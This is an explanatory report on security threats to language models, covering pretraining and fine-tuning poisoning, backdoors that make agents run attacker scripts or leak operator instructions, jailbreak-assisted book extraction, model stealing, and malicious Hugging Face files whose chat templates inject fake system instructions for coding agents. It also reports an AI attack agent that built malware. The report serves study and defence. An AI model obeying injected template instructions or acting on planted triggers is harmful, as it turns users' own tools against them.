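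The estimate probably overstates what an attacker could do, because the figure of 250 comes from documents of a different kind. Graf and colleagues' comments averaged 37.5 words, a small fraction of the length of the gibberish documents. Some developers also have a model rewrite scraped text before training on it. In the team's tests, rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two thirds of the false claims.

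### From gibberish to harmful commands

A model that produces gibberish on cue is a nuisance that its users would notice at once. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the experiment does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data. The largest model tested, with 13 billion weights, was also far smaller than the leading ones.

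Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the pretraining data, the web text used in the first phase of training, and then used clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The poisoned documents looked like manuals or programmers' notes and stated as fact that a certain trigger called for a command to download and run a script from the attacker's address. The attacker could replace that script at any time without touching the model again. One trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear on that company's computers without anyone planting it.

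With 0.1% of the data poisoned, a model with 4 billion weights issued the command on 92.7% of the test requests that contained such a path, compared with 51.9% for a model with 1.7 billion weights and 13.1% for one with 0.6 billion. However, a request counted as a success if the command appeared in at least one of 32 attempts, and a chance of only 8% per attempt would give a success rate of 93%. The attack also used about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as the gibberish experiment. A different trigger, a rare string hidden in material that the agent reads, worked on 10.5% of requests. When the team cut the poison to 2,500 documents, this trigger still worked on 1.4%, but they trained only one model that way. Hu and colleagues showed that poisoned web text can make an agent run an attacker's code, but not that a few hundred documents are enough.

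The wording of the poisoned documents mattered a great deal. With the file-path trigger, documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose reached 92.7%, while those that imitated a conversation between a user and a compromised agent reached only 3.2%. The more effective documents are also harder for a data filter to recognise.

An attacker who targets fine-tuning has a smaller dataset to poison, but needs access to data that developers usually select themselves. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) describes an attack by researchers at Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo that needed as few as 90 poisoned examples. The trigger was the length of the input, so there was no suspicious word to find. When the input passed a certain length, the model revealed its operator's confidential instructions. In another demonstration, once the conversation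 exceeded 700 tokens, the model tried to email it out in 75% of trials. The attack compromised the integrity of the training data and led to a loss of confidentiality. It would also violate privacy if the conversation were about a patient. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warn in *Trained to betray* (2026) that poisoned datasets and model files can also turn coding agents against their users.

Fine-tuning experiments were also run on larger models. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with between 1 and 70 billion weights, mostly by poisoning 10% of the fine-tuning examples. In the largest model, the best trigger raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 40% and made the model label harmful messages as safe 96% of the time. A trigger meant to make the same model's answers negative in tone worked only 8% of the time, although it had worked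 on several smaller models. The team found no consistent effect of model size. By contrast, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), which tested small add-on sets of weights, reports that a model with 7 billion weights needed fewer poisoned examples than one with 1.5 billion. None of these experiments poisoned the pretraining data of a model larger than 13 billion weights, so applying the 250-document result to today's leading models is still an extrapolation.

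### Whether later training removes the backdoor

After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive this training. They did find that more training on clean web text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

The later evidence conflicts on whether further training removes the effects of poisoning. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, the file-path backdoor worked on 92.0% of requests after clean fine-tuning, 91.3% after training on people's preferences between answers, and 92.7% after a final round of practice on computer tasks. Graf and colleagues poisoned models to favour one company over its competitor, and clean fine-tuning removed most of the effect. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, the added preference fell from 19 percentage points to 2.6.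 Larger models lost more of the effect than smaller ones. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training switched off a backdoor planted during fine-tuning, whereas the input-length backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task.

Hu and colleagues suggest that their backdoor lasted because the model had learned a false fact, and clean training taught it to use tools without correcting that fact. This would also explain why the conversation-style poison faded, since later training is full of conversations that teach other responses. The experiments differ in too many ways to confirm this explanation, but they do show that a company building on somebody else's model cannot rely on fine-tuning with its own clean data to remove what the model learned earlier.

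Attempts to remove the part of a model that holds a backdoor have had limited success. Hughes and colleagues tested models that answered harmful requests when given a trigger. Removing half of the attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, cut the attack's success rate from about 21% to 10%, but the models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. Backdoors that changed the tone of answers were harder to remove. After the team deleted 90% of the weights, the models did no better than chance on the knowledge test, yet the backdoor worked more often than before. A developer who finds poison in the pretraining data may have to retrain the model from scratch.

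### Searching for a hidden trigger

Ordinary tests do little to reveal a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored within one point of same-sized clean models on general benchmarks.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner that uses memorisation to find backdoors. According to The Hacker News (2026), it gets a model to reproduce memorised text, picks out suspicious strings, and ranks them by how closely the model's response to each resembles its response to a trigger. The scanner needs no prior knowledge of the backdoor, but it needs the model's weights, so customers who can only access a model over the internet can't use it.

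This approach works best when the trigger is a fixed string. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes a test of a publicly released scanner that reconstructs triggers. The scanner ranked the true trigger first on a model with an explicit trigger, but flagged none of 18 models whose poison affected a whole task without any trigger. Triggers based on a topic are also hard to find. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the trigger was obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, and only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was even loosely related to the subject.

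Hughes and colleagues tried a simpler method. They added each of about 24,000 candidate words to a set of prompts and ranked the words by how often the bad behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases, but the team had put it on the list themselves, which a real investigator could do only if they already suspected it. Three more complex methods, which built a trigger by trial and adjustment, never recovered the planted one.

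Filtering the data before training would avoid the search, but a filter would have to catch nearly every poisoned document, and models can acquire traits even from data that looks harmless. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before it takes them. Whatever the trigger was, the agent still has to issue the command, and the software around it can block unfamiliar commands, ask a person for approval, or run them where they can do no damage. These checks don't protect the clinic's summaries, where the harm is a missing drug dose and there is no command to block.

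### Poisoning outside the laboratory

In all the experiments above, researchers poisoned models or copies of data that they controlled. Evidence that anyone has poisoned a model in public use is much weaker. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs of the expired-domain attack in two image datasets by checking for domains that had changed owners and now served different pictures. They found one, and its new owner was only showing advertisements. They did not search text datasets or anything after 2023.

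Some people are trying to poison AI models. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who want to make the models useless, but their intention is not evidence that they have affected either model.

The most specific claim of a successful attack concerns DeepSeek's R1 model. According to Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories in 2025, DeepSeek trained on it, and users could then get past the model's safety restrictions. Banerjee and Aarne present this as proof that such attacks are already happening, but their source is an article that Pliny co-wrote. The story is plausible, since developers do train on public code. However, a phrase can get a model past its restrictions without having been planted, and Hughes and colleagues found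 many words that did. To show that the planted text was the cause, someone would have to find it in DeepSeek's training data, which outsiders cannot inspect, and show that the same model trained without it refuses the same requests.

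## Models: training text and parameters recovered from answers

A model also memorises text that nobody planted, which is an intrinsic flaw. Recovering that text from the model's answers is called extraction, and it usually takes some effort. A model can also memorise text that is practically impossible to extract by asking. Much of the best evidence on memorisation and extraction comes from novels, because anyone can compare a model's output with the printed book, but a model memorises a patient's address in the same way.

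### The odds of an exact repetition

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. The chance that it produces a particular passage is the product of the probabilities of that passage's tokens, each one calculated after the model has seen all the text before it:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If each token in a 50-token passage (about 37 words) has a probability of 0.9, the probability p of the whole passage is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. The chance of getting it at least once in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which passes one half at about 135 tries. Small changes in the probability per token greatly change the result. At 0.99, the passage appears in 60% of tries, and at 0.5, in fewer than one in a quadrillion.

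To repeat a 50-token passage, a model has to give almost every token a probability close to 1. This seldom happens with original prose unless the model has memorised the text. Someone who has the weights doesn't need to sample answers, because a single pass over the real text gives the probability of each token.

### Books in open-weight models

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied this calculation to 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They tested 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 that Meta and others had used for training. They picked half at random, and the other half included bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

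The team gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters through the book. They counted a continuation as extractable if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token.

Most of the models had memorised little or none of most of the books. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights. Extractable passages covered about 96% of the first Harry Potter novel, and passages that the model would reproduce at least half the time covered 43%. It had also memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 3.9% for a DeepSeek model and 5.8% for a Qwen model of similar size. But no model had memorised even 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, by one of the writers suing Meta. Llama's average across random passages from Books3 was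 only about 0.6%, so a model with a low average can still have memorised a few books almost entirely.

The tester takes every prompt from the book itself, so these figures don't show that a reader could extract the book. Cooper and colleagues therefore also gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of the Harry Potter novel and kept feeding its output back to it. They used a search method that follows several likely continuations at once, and the only other help they gave was a chapter heading whenever the model would otherwise have stopped. This produced a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages. They call it an extreme case that does not represent most of the books they tested.

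They also checked that their method detected memorized text rather than fluent guesses. Phi 4, whose developer had not trained it on whole copyrighted books, reproduced only widely copied quotations from one of the test books, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. The Llama models reproduced only copyright notices and popular quotes from books published after their training.

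### Books from commercial services

Commercial services make training text harder to extract. Their models answer questions instead of continuing a text and often refuse to recite books, and filters may block the text when a model does recite it. Customers usually cannot see the token probabilities. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such services in August and September 2025 for *Extracting books from production language models*. They supplied the opening of a book, asked the model to continue it word for word, and kept asking for more.

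Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the team used a known jailbreak that tries many variants of a request until one gets through. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the right order. For the first Harry Potter novel, the best runs gave these results:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Variants tried to get past refusals | Cost of the requests to continue |
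|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | none | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | none | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 | $1.37 |

The table doesn't rank the models by risk, because the team used different settings for each. Most of their attempts on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, and their attempts on one, *The Duchess War*, failed on all four services. Their attempts on a novel published in July 2025 also failed on all four, as expected, since none of the models could have trained on it.

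GPT-4.1 resisted best, refusing to continue after the first chapter, but it sometimes granted a request it had refused earlier. A refusal shows that a safeguard worked that time, but the text may still be in the weights. Ahmed and colleagues warned the four companies in September 2025 and found 90 days later that their method still worked on some of the systems.

### Telling memory from a good guess

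The team set a strict minimum of 100 words because a model that has never seen a particular book may still write a common phrase such as "two cups on the table" in the right place. The usual minimum in the field is 50 tokens, and a dispute over a more recent test shows why such a minimum matters.

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose. The models then reproduced passages, some more than 460 words long, from books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Models fine-tuned on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced text by over 30 other authors, whereas those fine-tuned on artificial stories reproduced very little. The team concluded that the models had memorized the books during earlier training and that fine-tuning had removed what kept them from reproducing the text.

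Liu and colleagues also reported that models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, accepts the long passages as genuine but rejects that figure. The figure counts any five-word match, pooled over 100 answers for each excerpt, and the detailed summary in the prompt could give away some of the wording. Liu and colleagues did compare their test books with unrelated books and with answers about them, but this only measures how often phrases match by chance, not how much a summary of the passage itself contributes to the matches.

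Their own breakdown supports much of the objection. When they fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, runs of five to nine words made up 76.6% of the matched text on average, and runs of 50 words or more made up 5.6%. In GPT-4o's output for *Coraline*, however, long runs covered 68.9% of the book. The experiment is good evidence that these models contain some well-known books, but it doesn't show that they contain 85–90% of a typical book.

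A better baseline comes from running the same test on text the model cannot have seen. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested the model OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after it. The model completed the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of the older passages and 1.84% of the newer ones, which it could not have memorised. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore only prediction. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%.

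The same comparison can reveal memorisation that no customer would ever encounter. Llama 3.1 70B gave much of *The Da Vinci Code* far higher probabilities than it gave a later novel by the same author. By that measure it had memorised 68.5% of the book, but only 12.3% was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 tries. Generating a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take a thousand tries per second for nearly seven times the age of the universe.

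Exact matching also misses near-copies, even though a patient's address would be just as recognisable with a comma missing. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives an example in which the exact passage had no chance of appearing, but a version within five token changes had an 86% chance.

Ordinary users see much less training text than these attacks extract. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, tested three models whose complete training data is public. After an everyday sentence, at most 3 answers in 10,000 copied 50 or more tokens of training text, compared with 14 to 52 when the prompt was the beginning of a training document. With no prompt, the models often copied as much as under attack, but most of the copied text was software licences, code and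 templates that occur many times in the data.

### Why repeated details are at risk

A passage that appears once in training changes the weights only slightly, and adjustments for billions of other words soon obscure the change. If the same telephone number appears repeatedly, the adjustments for it point in the same direction and add up.

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) measured this by adding text to the training data of its own models between 0 and 256 times. Some of the text was artificial biographies with details such as birthdays and email addresses. After training on 16 copies of a biography, a model with 8 billion weights could supply a missing detail almost every time if the attacker already knew most of the others. An attacker who knew only the name did much worse. Rewording the biography for each copy did not prevent the leak.

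A model trained on 500 billion tokens also memorized less than one trained on 100 billion when the number of copies was the same. Memorization of text that appeared only in the first quarter of training had weakened by the end. In the 250-document poisoning experiment, by contrast, more clean data gave hardly any protection. This may be because a backdoor needs only one simple association, while an email address has to be right in every character.

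Fine-tuning on a small, sensitive dataset is riskier because the sensitive details make up more of the text. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, put 800 email addresses and telephone numbers into such a dataset, each between 1 and 50 times. Their attacker knew the text that came before each address or number but had no access to the model's weights.

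| Model | Recovered after 5 appearances | After 10 | After 20 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.4% | 64.4% | 94.7% | Not shown here |
| Gemma-2-2B | 46.9% | 88.1% | Not shown here | Not shown here |
| Gemma-3-1B | Near zero | Near zero | 7.7% | 61.7% |

The table omits later figures for the first two models, which had already leaked nearly 90% or more of the details. Three small models from similar families leaked at very different rates, so a clinic's supplier cannot rely on a safe number of repetitions measured on someone else's model.

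A patient with a chronic illness might appear in twenty of the hospital group's forty thousand letters, each with the same telephone number. Removing duplicate letters would not help because only the number repeats, so the group would have to remove the telephone numbers from the letters.

*Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in language models, argues that people worry too much about exact recall of pretraining text, especially text that appeared fewer than four times. The experiments broadly support this for rare text. But some details appear on the web far more often, such as the access key that Truffle Security found 57,029 times.

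### Differential privacy

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the result of training. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record, M the training procedure, which involves chance, and S any set of possible results. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

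A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Suppose a model trained without a patient's letter would reveal her telephone number by luck once in a million attempts. With ε = 5 and δ = 0.00001, training on the letter could raise that chance to at most e⁵ × 0.000001 + 0.00001, or about 1 in 6,300, whatever else the attacker knows.

The limit covers only the effect of the runner's own record. If a model learns from other people that runners for a multiple sclerosis charity often have the disease, it can make the same guess about her without having seen her newspaper photograph. The limit also weakens quickly when a person appears in several records. With 50 records, ε rises to 250, and the limit no longer guarantees any meaningful protection.

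*Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) explains the usual method of differentially private training, which shrinks any single example's adjustment to the weights if it is too large, adds random noise, and tracks the privacy lost. When Noor and colleagues used it with ε = 5, their attack recovered none of the details in 9,600 attempts, even those that appeared 50 times. This is more protection than the formula guarantees for repeated details, and a stronger attack might recover some. Shrinking the adjustments without adding noise was unreliable. It delayed leaks in some models, but in Gemma-3-1B it raised recovery at 50 appearances from 61.7% to 83.3%.

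The noise also makes it harder for the model to learn its task. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Gemma-2-2B's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 73.8% and Llama-3.2-1B's fell from 78.8% to 47.4%. Guessing would score about 33%, since the test has three possible answers.

Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained entirely with differential privacy. Its makers warn that private fine-tuning alone can give a false sense of security, because the pretraining data remains exposed. Private pretraining also doesn't protect data added during fine-tuning. After Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma without differential privacy, they recovered 45.8% of the details that appeared 50 times in the fine-tuning data. Each supplier in the chain therefore has to protect the data it adds.

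### Recovering a layer from its outputs

A model's answers can also reveal part of the model itself, which is a loss of confidentiality. The last layer of a language model turns an internal list of numbers, called the hidden vector, into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The length of the hidden vector is the model's hidden width, which a developer may want to keep secret.

Imagine a model with four tokens and a hidden width of two. Its last layer is a matrix with the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), so a hidden vector (a, b) produces the scores a, b, a + b and a − b. An outsider asks three questions and sees only the scores:

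| Question | Hidden vector (secret) | Scores (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, −1) |
| Second | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 2) |
| Third | (5, 5) | (5, 5, 10, 0) |

The third row of scores is twice the first plus the second. Every new row will be some combination of the first two, however many questions the outsider asks, so the hidden width must be two. Those two rows also determine the matrix, except for the choice of internal coordinates, which doesn't affect the scores.

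In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered parameters from commercial models using ordinary customer access. For less than $20, they recovered the whole last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found that their hidden widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of GPT-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000.

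Customers did not normally see all the scores, but they could work them out by requesting the probabilities of the top few tokens and raising the score of any token they chose. OpenAI and Google changed their services after the team warned them. The mathematical relationship remains in any model built this way, so providers protect it by limiting what customers can see and adjust.

Recovering one layer of a model falls far short of producing a working copy. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) lists the isolated parts that others had already extracted from language models: the last layer, prompts, and the method for choosing the next token.

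### Copying behaviour through distillation

A competitor may not need the weights if it can distil the model, as the clinic's software company did with its developer's model. Distillation is common and legitimate, but it leads to disputes when the owner of the larger model has not agreed to it.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*, Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, many of them about coding and tool use.

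The numbers come from Anthropic, which made the accusation, and outsiders cannot check its account records or see how much the exchanges improved the other companies' models. Anthropic bases its complaint on its terms of service and its ban on access from certain regions. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting the accusation in Fortune, places it in a long-running debate about what separates fraud from standard industry practice.

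Distillation copies only the behaviour that the copier's questions bring out. The new model has its own weights and may have a different design. It can be good at coding but poor at tasks the copier did not ask about, and it may also inherit traits that nobody meant to copy. A thief who takes the weights file gets the whole model, including memorised text that never appeared in its answers, and can run or alter it outside the owner's control. Limits on accounts and unusual traffic can slow distillation, but they do not stop an employee from copying the weights to a memory stick.

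### Whether a model contains its training text

Courts have also had to decide whether a model's weights count as a copy of the text it memorised. GEMA, a German society that represents composers and songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. According to CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, a Munich court ruled on 11 November 2025 that OpenAI had infringed copyright by storing the lyrics in the model's parameters and by reproducing them in answers. Mondaq's account of the judgment mentions token probabilities "often close to 100%", which researchers also treat as a sign of memorisation.

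German law allows some copying for text and data mining, but the Munich Regional Court held that a lasting copy in the model does not serve that purpose. It accepted that removing text from a trained model is difficult but still made the provider responsible for preventing further infringement, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. Filtering the model's answers could help prevent infringement, but the copy would remain in the model.

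A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached the opposite conclusion in Getty Images' case against Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. The judge held that the model was not an infringing copy, because its weights did not store Getty's pictures. Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law* points out that Getty had withdrawn its claim about training and seems to have been unable to show nearly identical output.

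The London judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, and Ahmed and colleagues described the Munich ruling as under appeal in January 2026. *Lost in (incidental) memorization* sets out one argument open to OpenAI, that EU law permits the incidental inclusion of a work in other material. The Munich court had rejected this argument, holding that the other material must itself be a work. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the court also referred to a Hungarian case, C-250/25, in which the EU's highest court was to clarify related questions.

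The measurements suggest that how much a model memorizes varies from book to book. Llama 3.1 70B contains nearly all of one Harry Potter novel but almost none of *Sandman Slim*. Cooper and colleagues conclude that a model could count as a copy of some books and not of others, and that lawsuits on behalf of all authors at once are poorly suited to deciding whether a model is a copy.

Whether a model's weights legally count as a copy of the text it memorised matters most for models that anyone can download. A company that keeps its weights private can block memorised passages from appearing in answers, but a developer that publishes its weights distributes those passages with them. People downloaded Llama 3.1 70B from Hugging Face about 105,000 times in May 2025. If its weights are legally a copy of a novel it memorised, each download may have distributed another copy. US law allows damages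 of up to $150,000 for each work infringed.

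## Models: malicious files on public model hubs

Whoever uploads a model file can add a program that steals passwords, or an instruction that takes effect when someone uses the model. On 26 November 2026, the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories (folders that hold a model's files) on Hugging Face. It found five malicious repositories, which had 2,428 downloads by the next day, as Düzgün reported in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026).

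### How opening a model can run code

A program that only reads weights from a file gives an attacker little to exploit. But developers also want to save a model's structure and settings, and for years many used pickle, a tool included with the programming language Python. Pickle saves an object as a small program that rebuilds it. Opening the file runs that program, along with any commands an attacker has added. PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, has pickle files inside its own format. In January 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explained that PyTorch now loads only weights by default. If a user turns pickle loading back on, PyTorch runs only functions from an approved list.

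A repository can also include its own Python code, which a model with an unusual design may need in order to load. Hugging Face's Transformers library is supposed to run this code only if the user switches on an option called trust_remote_code, which lets a stranger's program run on the user's machine.

Several flaws let such code run with the option off. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes one that a single field in a model's configuration file could trigger. It affected versions of Transformers released over about six months, until March 2026, on computers that also had a particular add-on package. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) records another, in which data from the untrusted model's configuration overrode the user's choice.

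Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators, had a similar problem. It checked a repository's configuration in one request and fetched the code in another. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that an attacker could get code past the check by changing the configuration in the roughly 0.3 seconds between the two requests. Hugging Face fixed this in May 2026 by checking when the code loads. The security company that found the flaws attributed them to the habit of treating a repository's contents as passive data, and saw the same weakness in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face itself.

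Unit 42 found this practice in NVIDIA's NeMo library. A NeMo file contains weights and a configuration file that lists the components to build and their settings. NeMo passed the components' names to Hydra, a library maintained by Meta, and Hydra built whatever they referred to. NeMo's developers expected only the names of model components, but Hydra accepts the name of any Python function, including ones that run commands, and NeMo did not check the names. A malicious configuration file could therefore run an attacker's commands before the model started to load. The flaw had apparently existed since 2020, and more than 700 models on Hugging Face used the format.

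Salesforce's Uni2TS, a library for models that forecast trends, had the same flaw even though it loaded weights only from safetensors files. Safetensors is a Hugging Face format that holds only weights and metadata, so opening such a file runs no code. But Uni2TS also read a separate configuration file and passed part of it to Hydra.

NVIDIA and Salesforce fixed their libraries by accepting only approved components. Hydra's maintainers instead wrote a list of forbidden functions, which Unit 42 found trivial to evade because Python can reach the same function under several names. As of December 2025, Unit 42 knew of no attacks that used any of these flaws. It found that almost 50 of the roughly 100 libraries used by models on Hugging Face rely on Hydra in some way, though not necessarily in an unsafe way.

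### Two hiding places in a GGUF file

The five models that Malspark found did not rely on such a flaw. They were in GGUF, a common file format for running language models on one's own computer. A GGUF file begins with a table listing the position of each tensor (a block of weights), and programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio read only the parts listed there, so an attacker can add a program after the last tensor. The model works as before, and the added program does nothing until something else extracts and starts it.

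The other hiding place is the chat template, a small program that assembles the conversation into the text the model receives before each reply. It can also add text that never appears in the chat window. Llama.cpp and similar software run the template in a restricted environment, where it cannot start other programs. The attackers used it only to add sentences to the conversation and relied on the model and its user to carry out the rest of the attack.

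The account Mir2k used both places. On 22 and 24 November it uploaded two models, each with a normal template and a Windows trojan, a hidden program that gives an outsider control of the computer. On 26 November it replaced the templates so that the models began every reply with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. If a user pasted that line into a PowerShell window, the command extracted the trojan from the model file and ran it. The trojan could steal passwords saved in browsers, record keystrokes and the webcam, and mine cryptocurrency when the computer was idle.

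Another account, timdedid, published three identical models with no hidden program. If the user's latest message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction to download a script and run it in a hidden window. An ordinary chatbot cannot carry this out, but a coding agent often has permission to run commands. Its model receives the fake instruction in the same stream of text as the operator's real ones and cannot reliably tell them apart. The attack depends on the model following the instruction and the agent's software allowing the command. Malspark could not recover the script, so nobody has reported what it did.

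The timdedid backdoor was in the template, so a scanner that searches the weights would miss it. Replacing the template removes the backdoor without retraining. Düzgün also released a free tool that finds suspicious templates and hidden bytes and rebuilds the file with the same weights.

Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* had already described this method, which uses poisoned GGUF templates, in July 2025. According to TechIntelPro's *Pillar Security Exposes Poisoned GGUF Templates Threat on Hugging Face*, Pillar Security had told Hugging Face and LM Studio a month earlier, but neither treated the problem as a direct vulnerability, and both left users to vet what they download. That position is defensible because templates are meant to add text. However, Pillar Security had also shown that a repository can display a clean template online while the downloaded file contains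 a different one, so a careful user could inspect the wrong template.

### A copied description and an automated attacker

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake copy of Privacy Filter, the model that OpenAI released in April 2026 to mask personal information. The fake repository, set up in May, copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but added an instruction to run a script. The script pretended to train a model, then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and secretly ran it. The attacker could change this command at any time without editing the repository. On Windows, the command installed a program that stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and Discord accounts.

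The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. Of the accounts that liked it, 657 had names that fit one of two patterns, one of which was a first name and surname followed by three digits. HiddenLayer concluded that the download and like counts were almost certainly inflated, so they can't be used to estimate how many people ran the script.

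The campaign that the security company JFrog reported on 24 November 2026 relied much less on persuasion. JFrog is highly confident that ARTEX, an AI agent built to attack computer systems and running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, made and uploaded the files. The person directing it is unknown. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the agent published a fake version of a small Llama model that tried to run code through custom loading code, pickle files, and a template meant to break out of its restricted environment. The code collected passwords and access keys and uploaded them to the attacker's own Hugging Face repository.

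Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine and published its own OpenAI key and database password. Five hours later the account returned under a new name and uploaded another fake model. This one contained only code and no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the campaign's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign that data had been stolen from a real victim.

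### Who can fix what

These cases include intrinsic flaws, which would exist without an attacker, and extrinsic threats, which an attacker introduces. NeMo would have run any function named in a configuration file even if nobody had written a malicious one, so that flaw is intrinsic. So is the flaw in pickle, which runs whatever code a file contains. The trojan in Mir2k's files and the agent's credential stealer are extrinsic. Library maintainers can fix a loader once for everyone who installs the update, but a hub that removes an attacker's account stops only that account. The attacker in JFrog's case was back five hours later.

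The fake Privacy Filter hardly depended on a technical flaw. Users ran the script themselves, so no change to model formats would have helped. The nearest intrinsic cause was a trending list on which automated accounts could apparently raise a repository's rank.

### What each defence would have stopped

| Case | Loading weights only from safetensors | Hugging Face's scanning | Loading in isolation |
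|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo and Uni2TS flaws | No | Did not flag these formats | Would limit the damage |
| Mir2k | Would block the hidden program but not the template | No alert | Only if the user also pasted the command there |
| timdedid | No | No alert | Yes, if the agent also ran there |
| Fake Privacy Filter | No | Did not keep it off the trending list | Yes, if the script also ran there |
| JFrog's campaign | Would block the pickle files only | No warning for the second model | Only with no access keys inside |

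Safetensors files, unlike pickle files, can't run code when loaded. The safetensors loader also rejects a file with extra bytes at the end, which would have blocked Mir2k's trojan. But models in this format still come with a chat template, usually in a separate file, and Mir2k's template could have printed a command that downloaded the trojan from elsewhere. Default settings would have done more against the attacker JFrog described. PyTorch 2.6 or later blocks the attacker's pickle files, Transformers restricts the template, and the custom code runs only for users who turn on trust_remote_code.

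Scanning has a weaker record. Hugging Face checks pickle files with Picklescan, which in early 2025 relied on a list of dangerous functions. ReversingLabs, a security company, objected that other functions can run code too. It found two malicious models whose pickle files were deliberately broken. Python ran the commands at the start of each file before reaching the broken part, whereas Picklescan reported an error and missed them. The models seem to have stayed online for more than eight months, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025), and Hugging Face then improved the tool.

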